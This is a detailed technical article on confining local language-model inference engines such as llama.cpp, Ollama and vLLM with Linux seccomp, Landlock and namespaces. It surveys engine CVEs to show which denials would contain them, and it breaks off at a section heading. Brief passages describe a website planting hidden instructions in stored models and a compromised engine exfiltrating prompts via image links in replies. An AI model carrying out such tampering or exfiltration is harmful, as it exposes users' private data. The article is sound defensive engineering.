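# Sandboxing a local inference engine with the operating system's kernel, and refusing to start without isolation

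## What an inference engine is, and why its process is confined

An inference engine is the program that loads a trained language model and computes its replies. People run engines such as llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and MLX-LM on their own laptops and servers, often to keep their prompts on the machine. Sandboxing an engine means having the operating system block access to anything the engine does not need for this work, above all connections to other machines. A launcher is the small trusted program that sets up these restrictions and then starts the engine. A fail-closed launcher starts the engine only if every required restriction is in force.

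*Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) describes how the engine works. A model is a large file of numbers, called weights. The engine reads this file into memory, turns the user's text into numeric tokens, and runs them through the model's layers to get a probability for each possible next token. It picks one and repeats the process. The file also contains metadata, such as the shapes and sizes of the blocks of numbers (tensors), which the engine uses to decide how much memory to set aside and how far to read. So before it can answer anything, the engine has to parse a complicated binary file that a stranger may have written. llama.cpp, the code underneath Ollama, LM Studio, Jan and GPT4All, does this in C and C++, where programmers allocate and free memory by hand and mistakes can corrupt memory.

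While it runs, the engine holds prompts and replies in memory. It usually listens on a port, a numbered address where other programs can connect and send requests. llama-server, the web server that comes with llama.cpp, requires no password by default. The engine also has all the permissions of the user who started it, so it can read that user's SSH keys and cloud passwords, though it needs neither to compute a reply.

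### What the kernel can refuse

A running program is a process. By itself, a process can only compute on its own memory. To open a file, send data over the network or start another program, it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel usually grants or refuses the request based on the identity of the user running the process, so the engine is allowed to do whatever that user is allowed to do. When a process starts another program, the new process is its child and normally inherits its rights. A privilege is a right that ordinary users don't have, such as loading a driver or reading other people's files.

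Egress means connections that the process opens to other machines, and inbound connections are those that others open to it. Programs on the same machine can reach each other through the loopback address, usually 127.0.0.1, without using the network. Data flows both ways once a connection is open, so an engine with no egress can still send data to anyone who can connect to it.

A sandbox is a set of restrictions that the kernel enforces on a process and that the process cannot lift. For an inference engine, four denials matter most:

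- Egress: a compromised engine cannot send prompts or keys to a server of the attacker's choosing, or fetch more code from one.
- File writes: it cannot plant a program that runs at the next login, or tamper with stored models.
- Child processes: it cannot start a shell or any of the other tools already on the machine.
- Privileges: it has no extra rights with which to damage the rest of the system or undo the other restrictions.

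Reading files is not on the list, since an engine must read its weights. If nothing else limits reads, a compromised engine can still open the user's SSH keys, and the sandbox has to rely on denying egress to keep those keys from leaving the machine.

Many programs offer settings that resemble these denials, such as an offline flag or a switch for automatic updates. The program's own code enforces these settings, so they work only if every relevant path through that code checks them, and an attacker's code running in the same process can ignore them. A bug in the engine alone does not switch off a kernel denial, though a wrong configuration or a flaw in the kernel or a driver can still make it fail.

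### A hostile weights file

Harm can enter through the model, a request, or features that the engine's developers built in. Security researchers give each flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue, and a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS versions 3.1 and 4.0 often give the same flaw different scores.

Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in huggingface transformers via config injection* documents a failure of the `trust_remote_code` setting in Transformers, a widely used Python library for loading models. When the setting is off, as it is by default, a model's publisher is not supposed to be able to run code on the user's machine. In CVE-2026-4372, a field in the configuration file that accompanies the weights could name a second online repository, and the library downloaded and ran the Python code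 it found there without checking the setting. The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x where the optional `kernels` package was also installed, and version 5.3.0 fixed it. Its severity score is 7.8, though Pluto Security had proposed 9.6. Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of the affected versions but only about 1.7 million of `kernels` in the same period, and the smaller figure is the better guide to how many installations were exposed.

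Blocking outbound network access would have prevented this attack, because the hostile code was not in the model's own files and had to be downloaded. The block has to be in place the first time the library loads the model, since confining the library after it has fetched and loaded a model online is too late. Denying file writes would probably have made the download fail as well. Denying child processes would have done little, since the Python code ran inside the loading process and could read keys from there. Dropping privileges would have done nothing, since the keys belonged to the user anyway. Pluto Security advises treating model loading as code execution whatever the flags are, and doing it without credentials or outbound access. It cites a 2025 precedent in PyTorch, another Python library, where a crafted model file could run code even when the user had chosen the loading mode meant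 to prevent that (CVE-2025-32434, score 9.8).

The Ollama memory leak, CVE-2026-7482, was triggered by a malformed weights file and involved no foreign code. *Bleeding Llama* (2026), the advisory from Cyera, the security company that found the leak, explains that a weights file could declare far more data than it contained. When Ollama converted such a file into a new model, it read past the end of the real data and copied whatever lay next in memory into the model, which could include other users' prompts or API keys. The attacker could then have Ollama upload the model to an outside server, using a built-in feature for publishing models. None of this required a password. The Hacker News quotes the CVE description, which covers Ollama before version 0.17.1. The severity score is 9.1, although another copy of Cyera's advisory has 8.8 in one place.

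This is the best case for denying egress, because the upload would have failed. The engine would still have copied the secrets into a file on disk, and denying egress would not stop a different leak that returned data in the reply to a request. Denying writes to Ollama's model store would have interrupted the attack earlier, since both the malicious file and the new model had to be stored, but it would also have prevented anyone from importing models into the confined engine. The other two denials would not have affected the attack, which used Ollama's ordinary features and required neither a shell nor special rights.

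### A hostile request

The attacker in the Ollama case also had to reach the server. Cyera estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers are reachable from the internet, and says Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default. But The Hacker News reports that the Windows client listens on 127.0.0.1, so the default seems to depend on how people install it.

Listening only on loopback gives limited protection, because the user's web browser also runs on the machine. SC Media's *Nvidia NemoClaw vulnerability allows full control of AI agent’s local model server* describes a finding by Oasis Security, CVE-2026-65105, in Nvidia's NemoClaw tool for AI agents. A malicious website could use the visitor's browser to control the Ollama server behind NemoClaw and add hidden instructions to the stored models. Denying file writes would protect the stored models from that kind of tampering, but it would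 not stop the website from sending requests.

Tokarev and Itach, of Cyera's research team, presented ten flaws in llama.cpp at the DEF CON 34 security conference in August 2026, numbered CVE-2026-43622 to CVE-2026-43632 with one number unused. The two most serious, CVE-2026-43631 and CVE-2026-43632, are in llama-server and score 9.2 under CVSS 4.0 and 8.1 under 3.1. They affect a server only if the operator has turned on an option that unloads the model when the server is idle. A request that arrives at the wrong moment can then make the server use memory it has already released, which an attacker may have refilled. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* describes that moment as very narrow. The researchers got the server to read from an address they controlled roughly once in 100 attempts, but did not go on to run their own code, which would have taken further work. When they checked build b9445 on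 June 1, 2026, five of the ten flaws were still unpatched, including these two.

If an attacker did that further work with all four denials in force, their code could not start a shell, connect out to another server or leave behind a program to run at the next login. It could still crash the engine, read the prompts in memory and falsify replies. It could also send what it had read back over the attacker's original connection, so a launcher has to restrict who may connect to the engine as well as where the engine may connect.

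In the same research, Tokarev and Itach achieved code execution in an Android app built on llama.cpp's older sample code (CVE-2026-70640, score 7.3, builds b1886 to b7445). Two of Android's kernel mechanisms, seccomp (which filters system calls) and SELinux (which enforces access rules across the system), blocked the usual next step of running a shell command. The researchers instead targeted functions inside the app, through which an attacker could read the app's private files and use its network access. Denying child processes still left most of the damage possible. On this evidence, it is weak protection unless egress is also denied and reads are at least partly limited.

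CVE-2026-137567 affects a different part of llama.cpp, the optional RPC server, which spreads one model's work over several machines. According to ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), which reproduces the official description, builds from b11450 up to but not including b12658 let anyone who could reach the RPC server write outside the intended memory, which could crash the server or let them run code. The flaw scores 9.3 under CVSS 4.0. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) gives 9.8, and adds that the flaw does not affect people who never start the RPC server and that nobody had reported an attack by late November. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* lists an earlier flaw of this kind in the same server, patched in b8492.

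Denying egress does not keep this attacker out, because the attack arrives as inbound traffic, which the RPC server exists to accept. The four denials would limit what happens after a takeover, as they would with llama-server. It is better not to run the RPC server, which llama.cpp's *README.md* calls "fragile and insecure". The four denials also do nothing against some other attacks. Faisal mentions CVE-2026-137057, which let a request hang llama-server and exhaust its memory until build b12604 fixed it. A cap on the engine's memory would contain this attack.

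llama.cpp's maintainers do not claim that their code can stand alone against such input. llama.cpp's *SECURITY.md* calls it "crucial to sandbox the model execution", and advises those who cannot isolate the engine to avoid both llama-server and the RPC server.

### The engine's own updater and telemetry

Some engines open outside connections without any request from the user. Ollama's Windows client starts at login, checks for updates in the background and installs them silently. CERT Polska's *CVE-2026-42248* (2026) describes two flaws in this updater. In CVE-2026-42248, the routine that should verify an update's signature always reports success. In CVE-2026-42249, the update server's reply can influence where the downloaded file is saved, including the Startup folder, from which Windows runs programs at login. Each has a severity score of 7.7, according to The Hacker News. CERT Polska confirmed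 that versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5 are vulnerable. Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say* reports that Striga, the company that discovered the flaws, found the same code in every release through 0.22.0, and that its co-founder Bartłomiej Dmitruk said in early May 2026 that 0.23.0 had no fix either. This attack is harder than the memory leak because the attacker must control the reply to the update check, for example by compromising the update server or intercepting the connection.

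Denying either network egress or write access to the Startup folder would have stopped the attack. Without egress, the client never receives the reply, and without write access, it can't put the file where Windows will start it automatically. Denying child processes would keep the client from running a bad installer itself, but it wouldn't stop the planted file, because Windows starts that file rather than the engine. Dropping privileges would not have helped either, because the planted program runs with the user's ordinary rights.

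All of this assumes that the sandbox contains the right process. The Windows client bundles the model server with a chat window, a tray icon and the updater, and a launcher that confines the server but not the client confines the wrong part.

Dmitruk's interim advice was to turn off automatic downloads in Ollama's settings, which stops the check before any reply arrives. This works only as long as Ollama's code applies the setting. Denying egress has a drawback too, because a confined engine cannot patch itself and someone has to bring in fixes such as Ollama 0.17.1 from outside the sandbox.

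Some programs send usage reports, called telemetry, to their developers. This requires neither a flaw nor an attacker, and of the four denials, only the denial of egress affects it.

### Confining the engine or confining an agent's commands

An AI agent is a program that lets a model act, for example by running shell commands. Several products sandbox those commands, which is different from sandboxing the engine, though the two are easily confused. *Enable shell execution*, from the documentation of mistral.rs, another inference engine, describes an option that limits what commands requested by the model can access. A commit to llama.cpp's *server* lets operators run the server's built-in tools in a container or on a remote machine. Both are sensible, but neither restricts the engine's own process, which parses the weights file and holds the prompts.

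The two kinds of confinement do overlap in their handling of child processes. Corona (2026) reported that llama-server with certain tools enabled can end up running arbitrary shell commands, and that an API key does not prevent this if the targeted user's interface already has the key. An engine that cannot start child processes cannot run such commands itself, so anyone who wants the tools has to run them in a separate process with its own sandbox.

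## Listing what the engine needs and what to deny

Building a sandbox starts with listing everything the engine opens, creates or starts, so that the launcher can deny the rest. If the rules deny too much, the engine stops working and people are tempted to switch the sandbox off. The engine remains dangerous if they deny too little.

*GlucoAgent* (2026), a paper on forecasting blood glucose, includes a short list of this kind. Its system runs small programs in a Linux sandbox that contains one read-only input file, one writable scratch directory, a read-only copy of Python and the base system. The sandbox excludes the user's home directory and credentials and has no network access. An inference engine needs a longer list because it does different things at different times.

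### What each phase uses

llama-server goes through up to four phases: it downloads a model, loads it, warms up and then serves requests. Debian's *LLAMA-SERVER(1)*, a manual page from August 2026, lists the options that determine what it touches along the way.

| Phase | Files read | Files written | Sockets | Devices | Processes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Download | Certificates for checking the remote site | Model cache | Outgoing connections to the site | None | One |
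| Load | Engine and its libraries, weights, optional extras | Log file, if enabled | Listening socket may already be open | Graphics processor, if used | One, with threads |
| Warm-up | Weights | None on a CPU | Nothing new | Same as for loading | One, with threads |
| Serve | Weights again after an idle unload, optional media files | Optional logs and saved conversation state | One listening socket and the connections it accepts | Same as for loading | One, unless tools or several models are in use |

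Optional files include a projector that lets a model take images, a draft model that guesses tokens ahead of the main one, and any files that hold chat templates or API keys. Each adds a path to the inventory.

By default, llama-server maps the weights file into memory, and the kernel loads parts of it as the engine uses them. This takes only read access. The options to lock the whole model in memory and to raise the process's priority can require extra rights, because Linux normally limits both for ordinary users. With both options left at their defaults, the engine needs no special privilege.

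Warm-up is an empty run of the model. On a CPU, it needs only memory and threads. Some engines that use a graphics processor compile code during warm-up, according to pkg.go.dev's *sandbox* (2026), the documentation for a Go package that confines an AI agent's work. They write the code to a temporary directory and run it from there, so they fail to start if the sandbox forbids execution in that directory.

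The engine may still need to read files after it starts serving. If the operator has turned on idle unloading, the first request after an unload makes the engine read the weights again. Other paths may be unknown until a request names them. For this reason, llamafile, which packages llama.cpp as a single executable, leaves reads open by default, according to its documentation page *Security*. An optional setting limits reads to certain directories, including the one that holds the weights. Everything else in that directory stays readable too, so the weights should have their own directory.

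Writes are easier to remove. llama-server can save conversation state, logs and prompts to disk, but it can answer requests without saving any of them.

### A separate program for downloading

llama-server can fetch models from Hugging Face (a large public site for models), Docker Hub or any web address. This is convenient, but it means that the serving process needs egress, a writable cache and sometimes an access token. Some downloads are also easy to miss. When llama-server fetches a model from Hugging Face, it also fetches the projector file if there is one, and preset options such as `--gpt-oss-20b-default` can download weights as well.

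The example start command in Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* puts a Hugging Face token in the server's environment, leaves offline mode off and mounts a writable cache. An attacker who took over that server would have the token and a network connection to send it over.

llamafile does better, since it finishes the download before it installs its sandbox. But the process that later parses the weights has already handled the remote site's replies without confinement, and any token it used may still be in its memory. A separate downloader avoids this. It needs outgoing connections, perhaps a token, and write access to one directory, and it exits before the engine starts. It should copy files without ever loading them, because loading was the step at which the Transformers flaw ran foreign code. It also has to fetch every extra file in advance, as the confined engine cannot go back for one.

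The launcher can then check the model file. *Caleta* (Fisa, 2026) describes a launcher for llama-server that compares the file's size and SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint of its contents, with expected values, and does not start the engine if either differs. It reads the file in blocks of 1 MiB, so checking a large model takes little memory. A match shows only that the file is the expected one. The file may still be unsafe to parse, and the expected hash is only as trustworthy as its source.

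Someone could also replace the file between the check and the load, as Fisa acknowledges. The launcher can largely prevent this by keeping checked models where neither the engine nor the user's other programs can write.

Caleta starts llama-server with its `--offline` option, but Fisa does not treat that as a firewall. The option is still useful when the kernel blocks network access, because it makes the engine use local files instead of trying connections that will fail.

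### The loopback problem

Once another program does the downloading, the serving process has no reason to connect to anything, but it still has to answer clients on the same machine. The bluntest way to deny egress is to remove the process's access to the host's network. On Linux, the service manager systemd can do this by giving the program a private network that contains only its own loopback interface. Linux Audit's *PrivateNetwork setting* notes that the program then has no network communication with the host. Local clients therefore cannot reach the server, because its 127.0.0.1 address is on a different network from theirs.

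The Go package's function for starting a model server leaves the network on so that the host can reach the server. According to pkg.go.dev, putting containers on an internal network would block outbound traffic but also break the port forwarding that clients depend on. The package therefore relies on the engine's own configuration to keep it offline, and adds a filtering proxy where necessary. Without the proxy, that configuration is the only protection against a compromised engine reaching the network.

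One solution is to let the engine accept connections but not open them. Accepting and connecting are separate system calls, so the kernel can allow one and refuse the other. llamafile's server does this on Linux, and clients can still use an ordinary port. The rule also has to cover UDP, which lets a program send a message without connecting first. It should forbid outgoing connections to loopback as well, since another local program, such as a web proxy, might pass the data on. But the rule breaks any program that acts as its own client. llamafile's default mode runs a chat interface and a server in one process, and *Security* confirms that this mode gets no sandbox because the chat interface must connect to the server.

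Alternatively, the launcher can open the listening socket itself and start the engine with no usable network. The engine inherits the socket and accepts clients through it. *systemd.socket(5)*, the manual page for systemd's version of this arrangement, recommends it. Red Hat showed that a container can serve the internet this way with its network disabled. In its test, a download from inside the container failed until the network was restored.

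This approach also closes a small gap that Fisa found in Caleta, where another local program could take the chosen port before the engine started listening on it. However, the engine needs code for taking over an open socket, and Debian lists no such option for llama-server. The inherited socket still belongs to the host's network, so denying outgoing connections as well is prudent in case a compromised engine tries to reuse it.

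A third possibility is a Unix domain socket, which clients reach through a file path instead of a port. llama-server creates one when its `--host` value ends in `.sock`. On Linux this works even if the engine has no network, as long as both sides can see the file. File permissions control who can connect, but sockets that systemd creates are open to every local user by default. Web pages cannot connect to such a socket directly, which rules out the browser route that Oasis Security found in NemoClaw. However, the engine needs permission to create one file, and many clients accept only a host and port.

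The launcher can serve those clients by running a small relay outside the sandbox, which listens on a loopback port and forwards requests to the engine. The relay can also filter requests. Caleta's relay forwards only health checks, model lists and chat requests. It requires a key by default, checks which website a browser request came from and handles at most 32 requests at once. If the engine has no network, the relay needs a file socket or another channel set up in advance to reach it. Because the relay handles untrusted data outside the engine's sandbox, its code should be short and it should have no outbound network access.

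Letting an unmodified llama-server accept connections but not open them takes the least work on systems that support such a rule. A file socket behind a relay takes more work, but it gives better control over who connects and needs no network in the sandbox.

### Engines that start other processes

By default, llama-server serves a single model, according to llama.cpp's *llama-server Development Documentation*. It runs as one process with many threads, which work in parallel and share the same memory and rights. A ban on child processes must still allow the server to create threads.

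llama-server also has a router mode for several models. In Debian's *server-models.cpp*, the source code for build 8611, the router starts a new llama-server for each model it loads, gives it a port on 127.0.0.1 and connects to that port to forward requests. A ban on child processes would stop this, and so would a ban on outgoing connections. Ollama's source code for version 0.9.0 also runs each loaded model in a separate server process with its own port.

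vLLM splits up even a single model. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes an API server, an engine core that schedules the work, and one worker for each graphics processor, with sockets linking the API server to the core. That makes at least three processes. A typical server with four graphics processors has six, and one example with eight has 17. vLLM's *Security* lists additional internal connections, including one for moving cached results that uses port 14579 by default, and those belong in the inventory too.

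With llama.cpp, the launcher can keep the ban intact by starting one confined server per model instead of using the router. vLLM needs a looser rule that lets it start its own programs, with every new process inheriting the sandbox. This rule can still block a shell, but it protects far less because vLLM is written largely in Python, and an attacker who can start a Python interpreter can do much of what a shell would allow. vLLM's processes also have to connect to one another. They can do so over a shared private network, with an inherited socket or a file socket as the only way in from outside.

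### What the engine inherits

A new process normally receives a copy of its parent's environment variables, which are named settings that often include access tokens and cloud keys. File and network rules do not remove these variables. In router mode, llama-server passes its entire environment to each child process.

Inherited variables can also change how the engine behaves. Many llama-server options can be set this way, so a leftover `LLAMA_ARG_TOOLS` could enable the built-in shell tool even if the command line doesn't. Users can also create conflicting variables accidentally. Red Hat's *Environment variables* warns users of Kubernetes, a system for running containers, not to name a service `vllm`, because Kubernetes would create variables with the same prefix as vLLM's own settings, and the two could conflict.

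Caleta deletes inherited environment variables that begin with `LLAMA_ARG_`, along with `LLAMA_API_KEY`, but Fisa points out that other variables and future options could still affect the engine. The Go package and the glucose system take the safer approach of starting with an empty environment and adding only what the engine needs. Secrets should stay off the command line, where other processes can see them. The Go package can pass them through standard input, and llama-server can read its API keys from a file.

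Open files need the same care. Kernels generally check access when a process opens a file, so a file that was already open can remain usable even if the sandbox denies its path. Similarly, Red Hat notes that a systemd rule restricting which sockets a program may create does not affect those it inherits. The engine can therefore use a listening socket from the launcher, but it can also use a connection left open by mistake, which is dangerous.

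A socket can give a process significant access even if it contains no secret. In Docker's sandbox product, for example, confined processes can use a forwarded connection to the user's SSH agent, the program that holds SSH keys, to sign with those keys without reading them. The launcher should close everything except standard input, output and error, plus any socket it passes on deliberately. On Windows, it should take the same precaution with handles, which programs use to refer to open files and other objects.

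### A worked example

Suppose the model is a single 5 GB weights file that another program has already downloaded and checked. The engine is llama-server, running on the CPU and listening on one loopback port:

```
llama-server --model /models/example/weights.gguf --device none \
  --host 127.0.0.1 --port 8080 --offline --cache-ram 2048
```

| Resource | Granted | Denied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading files | Engine, its libraries, the weights file and the system files these need | Home directory, SSH keys, other models |
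| Writing files | None; log messages go to standard output | Creating, changing or deleting any file |
| Incoming connections | TCP on 127.0.0.1, port 8080 | All other addresses and ports |
| Outgoing connections | None | All, including UDP, name lookups and loopback |
| Devices | Basic ones, such as the source of random numbers | Graphics processor, camera, microphone, disks |
| Processes | The engine and its threads | All child processes and other programs |
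| Privileges | No more than an ordinary user has | Administrator rights and any means of gaining them |
| Environment | A few fixed settings and a new `LLAMA_API_KEY` | Everything else from the user's session |
| Open files and handles | Empty standard input, plus output and error | Everything else |
| Memory | Weights and working memory, up to a fixed cap | Anything above the cap |

The launcher creates the API key and gives it only to approved clients. A compromised engine gains little by reading the key, because the key only grants access to the engine itself.

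The memory cap has to leave room for the prompt cache and the conversation being processed. llama-server's prompt cache can grow to 8,192 MiB by default, which is more than the weights take up, so the command limits the cache to 2,048 MiB. The conversation's maximum length comes from the model unless the operator sets one.

This policy rules out saving conversations, using built-in tools and importing models through the engine. Idle unloading would still work but is better left off, because the two most serious llama-server flaws that Tokarev and Itach found depend on it.

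### Data that leaves in the reply

Even if the kernel enforces every row of the table, the engine still sends data out of the sandbox each time it answers. A compromised engine could put one user's prompt into another user's reply. It could also include an image link with part of the prompt hidden in its URL. A chat program that loads images automatically will send that text to the attacker's server using its own network access. The kernel cannot distinguish such a reply from an ordinary one.

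Protection against this has to come from outside the engine's sandbox. People who must not see each other's prompts should have separate engines, and chat programs should not load links from a reply without asking the user. Prompts can also remain in the client's history, in crash reports or in swap, the disk space the system uses when memory runs short.

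## Confining the engine on Linux

On Linux, the launcher has to combine several kernel mechanisms because no single sandbox covers the whole policy. A flag and a set of capabilities limit privileges, seccomp limits system calls, Landlock limits files and ports, and namespaces hide whole resources such as the network. A user can apply most of these without administrator rights, and every process that the engine starts inherits them.

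### Privileges

Some programs run with more rights than the person who starts them. The `sudo` file, for example, has a set-user-ID mark, which makes the kernel run it as root, the administrator account. The launcher prevents this by setting the `no_new_privs` flag on itself with one system call, `prctl`. From then on, the kernel ignores such marks on any program that the launcher or its children start, and nothing can clear the flag.

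The `no_new_privs` flag blocks only new rights, so a process keeps those it already had and can still request actions from a privileged service that is already running. Launchers also need the flag because the kernel requires it before an ordinary user can install a seccomp filter or Landlock rules. Otherwise a user could start `sudo` under rules that make it malfunction while it runs as root.

Linux divides the powers of root into about forty capabilities. For instance, `CAP_NET_ADMIN` covers network configuration, and `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` covers mounting file systems and much else. An engine that an ordinary user starts normally has no capabilities to drop. The launcher needs to drop them when it starts as root or inside a container, where the container software often leaves some in place. It first empties the bounding set, which limits the capabilities any later program can gain, while it still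 has the capability this step requires. It then switches to an ordinary user and group and clears any remaining capabilities.

Dixon, in *Linux containers in 500 lines of code*, describes capabilities as "coarse limits" on root. Dropping them leaves the user's ordinary rights untouched.

### Filtering system calls with seccomp

With seccomp, a process attaches a filter to its own system calls. The filter is a short program in BPF, a simple instruction set whose programs the kernel can check before running them. At each system call, the kernel gives the filter the call's number, the processor architecture and up to six arguments. Depending on the filter's result, the kernel carries out the call, returns an error or kills the process. If a process has several filters, the strictest result applies.

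The filter receives a system call's arguments only as numbers. For `socket`, which creates a network endpoint, the numbers are the kind of network, the type of connection and the protocol, so a filter can allow TCP and refuse UDP. For `connect`, the destination is stored in memory and the argument is only its address in memory. The filter cannot read that memory, so it can refuse every outgoing connection but cannot allow just some destinations. It cannot check file paths for the same reason.

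A separate supervising process can read that memory, but another thread of the confined program may change it between the check and the call. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for AI agents' commands that avoids this problem. Its supervisor copies the destination once, checks the copy, and then makes the connection itself using a duplicate of the program's socket. The extra work is worthwhile for an agent that must reach certain sites, but for an inference engine it is enough to refuse the call outright.

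Denying child processes takes more care, because Linux uses the same call, `clone`, to create processes and threads. A flag in its first argument distinguishes the two, so on common processors the filter can allow `clone` for threads and refuse it otherwise. The newer `clone3` keeps its flags in memory, where the filter cannot read them. The patch series *[PATCH v2 0/9] Landlock* notes that this forces container software to block `clone3` entirely. The filter should return ENOSYS ("no such call") for `clone3`, so that the GNU C library falls back to `clone`. If the filter returns EPERM ("not permitted") instead, the library does not try `clone`, and the engine cannot create threads.

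The launcher also can't forbid `execve`, the call that replaces the running program with another, because it needs that call to start the engine. It has to use Landlock instead to limit which files can run. An engine that installs its own filter after starting, as llamafile does, can forbid `execve`.

A seccomp filter must check the architecture before the call number, because the same number can mean different things in 32-bit and 64-bit programs. It must also block `io_uring_setup`, the call that creates an io_uring queue. Programs use this queue, held in shared memory, to submit operations to the kernel, including opening and connecting sockets, and seccomp cannot filter those operations individually. According to the mistral.rs documentation, its sandbox for Python code written by a model blocks `io_uring_setup`. The published code of localgpt 0.1.3, an AI assistant that runs on the user's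 machine, blocks twelve network calls and `ptrace` but not `io_uring_setup`, so its network denial is incomplete wherever io_uring is available.

Both projects list the system calls they refuse and allow the rest. Listing the allowed calls instead is stricter, because calls added in later kernels are denied by default, but the engine can then break when it or its C library is updated. For an engine that changes as often as llama.cpp, a list of refused calls is more practical, provided that the rule for `socket` allows only TCP, since a list of refused protocols could easily miss an unusual one.

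### Restricting files with Landlock

Landlock lets an ordinary program restrict its own access by file path and network port, which covers part of what seccomp cannot. Salaün (2024) explains in *Landlock* that he created it because many earlier Linux access controls were available only to administrators, who wrote policies separately from the programs and tended to make them too broad.

The kernel documentation, which is also by Salaün (2026) and also titled *Landlock*, sets out three steps:

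1. The launcher creates a ruleset and lists the kinds of access that it handles, such as reading files, writing files or connecting over TCP. The kernel will deny these by default.
2. It adds rules that grant exceptions, such as reading anything below `/usr`.
3. It applies the ruleset to itself. After that, it can add further restrictions but never remove any.

With one minor exception, any kind of access missing from the list in step 1 stays allowed. A ruleset that handles only file access therefore leaves the network unrestricted. A process can have up to 16 rulesets, and an action is allowed only if all of them allow it.

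Landlock cannot yet restrict calls that change a file's permissions, owner or timestamps, or that check whether a file exists. An engine with no write access could therefore still make one of the user's private files readable by everyone on the machine. To prevent this, the launcher can use seccomp to block the calls that make such changes, or run the engine under a separate account that owns no files. In a container, Landlock rules should name paths as the engine sees them, because rules on the underlying image layers do not carry over to the combined file tree.

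Without any rule, Landlock stops a confined process from using `ptrace` and related calls to inspect or control a process outside its sandbox, even if both belong to the same user. This keeps a compromised engine from reading passwords out of the memory of the user's other programs.

### Landlock versions

Each Landlock version, which the documentation calls an ABI, adds to what came before.

| Version | Linux kernel | What it added |
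| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.13 | Reading, writing, creating, deleting and executing files |
| 2 | 5.19 | Rules for moving or linking files between directories, which version 1 always denied |
| 3 | 6.2 | Truncating files |
| 4 | 6.7 | Binding TCP sockets to a port and connecting to one |
| 5 | 6.10 | Device commands (`ioctl`) |
| 6 | 6.12 | Signals and abstract Unix sockets that reach outside the sandbox |
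| 7 | 6.15 | Control over the logging of denials |
| 8 | 7.0 | Applying the rules to all threads at once |
| 9 | 7.1 | Connecting to Unix sockets that have a file path |
| 10 | 7.2 | Binding UDP sockets and sending to a UDP port |
| 11 | 7.3 | Setting `no_new_privs` in the same step as the rules |
| 12 | 7.4 (in testing) | Using capabilities and namespaces |

Landlock version 12 is the latest in the October 2026 documentation. It is missing from Salaün's *Landlock update for v7.3-rc1* (2026), which lists the changes for Linux 7.3, so it will presumably arrive with 7.4. TecAdmin's *Linux 7.4 Preview* (2026) puts the expected release of 7.4 around December 20, 2026, and reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernels, plans to make 7.3 the next long-term version. Servers on long-term kernels would then stay on Landlock version 11 for some time.

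A kernel's version number doesn't guarantee that Landlock is available, because a distribution can build its kernel without Landlock or leave it off at boot. The launcher should instead call `landlock_create_ruleset` with a version flag, which returns the Landlock version or one of two errors that show whether the kernel lacks Landlock or has it disabled.

Salaün recommends dropping any right that the kernel doesn't support. This makes sense for a document viewer, where partial protection is better than none, but it is dangerous in a launcher that promises to deny egress. On a kernel with Landlock ABI version 3, the documentation's sample code drops the TCP rules and continues with the network open. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock refuses to run below version 6, while localgpt prints a message and continues. The section "Starting the engine only when isolation is in force" discusses that choice.

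Version 6 is a reasonable minimum for the worked example too. Version 3 is necessary because a process under an earlier version can empty a file it isn't allowed to write to. Version 4 adds the TCP rules, and version 6 prevents a compromised engine from sending signals that stop the user's other programs. seccomp can substitute for the later UDP and Unix socket rules.

### What the network rules leave open

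Landlock's network rules specify a protocol and a port, but not an address. A rule that allows connections to port 443 therefore allows them to any host. Similarly, a rule that lets the engine listen on port 8080 does not restrict it to 127.0.0.1, so a compromised engine could reopen that port on every network interface. seccomp can't prevent this either, because its filters can't read the memory that holds the address passed to `bind`.

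The rules also cover only some protocols. UDP is open before version 10, and ICMP, the protocol behind `ping`, is not covered. Salaün's documentation describes a correction that stopped the TCP rules from applying to related protocols such as SCTP and Multipath TCP. Multipath TCP can connect to ordinary TCP servers, so on a corrected kernel, an engine that may not open TCP connections can still reach those servers unless something else stops it.

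A seccomp rule on `socket` closes these protocol gaps. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a sandbox that uses one to block UDP and raw sockets, while Landlock limits TCP connections to the port of a local proxy. The port rule by itself would also allow connections to the same port on a remote machine, so this design needs another check on the address. For an inference engine, the filter can refuse `connect` altogether and allow only IPv4 sockets that use ordinary TCP.

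If the filter refuses `connect`, a program can still open a connection with TCP Fast Open, the one remaining way, which combines connecting with sending the first data. The program requests this through a flag on the send call. The flag is a plain number, so the filter can check it and refuse the call.

The other solution is an empty network namespace. It cuts off every internet protocol with no list to maintain, but local clients then have to reach the engine through an inherited socket or a Unix socket.

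### Namespaces

A namespace gives a process its own private copy of some system resource. Four kinds are useful here.

A **user namespace** has its own user IDs and does not restrict a process by itself. A process that creates one receives every capability inside it but remains an ordinary user outside. An unprivileged launcher needs those capabilities to create the other three kinds of namespace.

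A **network namespace** starts with only a loopback interface, which is switched off. Programs inside it have no route to the network and cannot reach abstract Unix sockets outside it, since Linux ties these to the network namespace. They can still reach Unix sockets that have a file path, and some of those lead to services that can start programs outside the sandbox, so the sandbox also needs a file restriction.

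A **mount namespace** has its own file tree. The launcher builds a small tree that contains the engine, its libraries and the weights file, all read-only, then makes it the root directory and detaches the old one. The engine then has no path to the user's SSH keys. Read-only mounts also block the permission changes that Landlock doesn't block. Linuxiac's *Linux Kernel 7.3 Is Out with New FailFS, Scheduler Changes, and More* describes FailFS, a small new file system on which file operations deliberately fail, as a building block for such trees.

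A **process namespace** has its own list of processes, so the engine cannot see or signal those outside. The engine can still create child processes inside it. The namespace applies only to processes created after the launcher sets it up, so the launcher has to start one more process. mistral.rs skips the process namespace for that reason.

In the June edition of the Landlock documentation, Salaün (2026) points out that namespaces are not designed for access control and cannot express fine-grained rules. A namespace either contains a resource or leaves it out, which suits the egress rule well. For files, Landlock is easier to use than namespaces because the launcher doesn't have to assemble a new file tree.

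### Where user namespaces are missing

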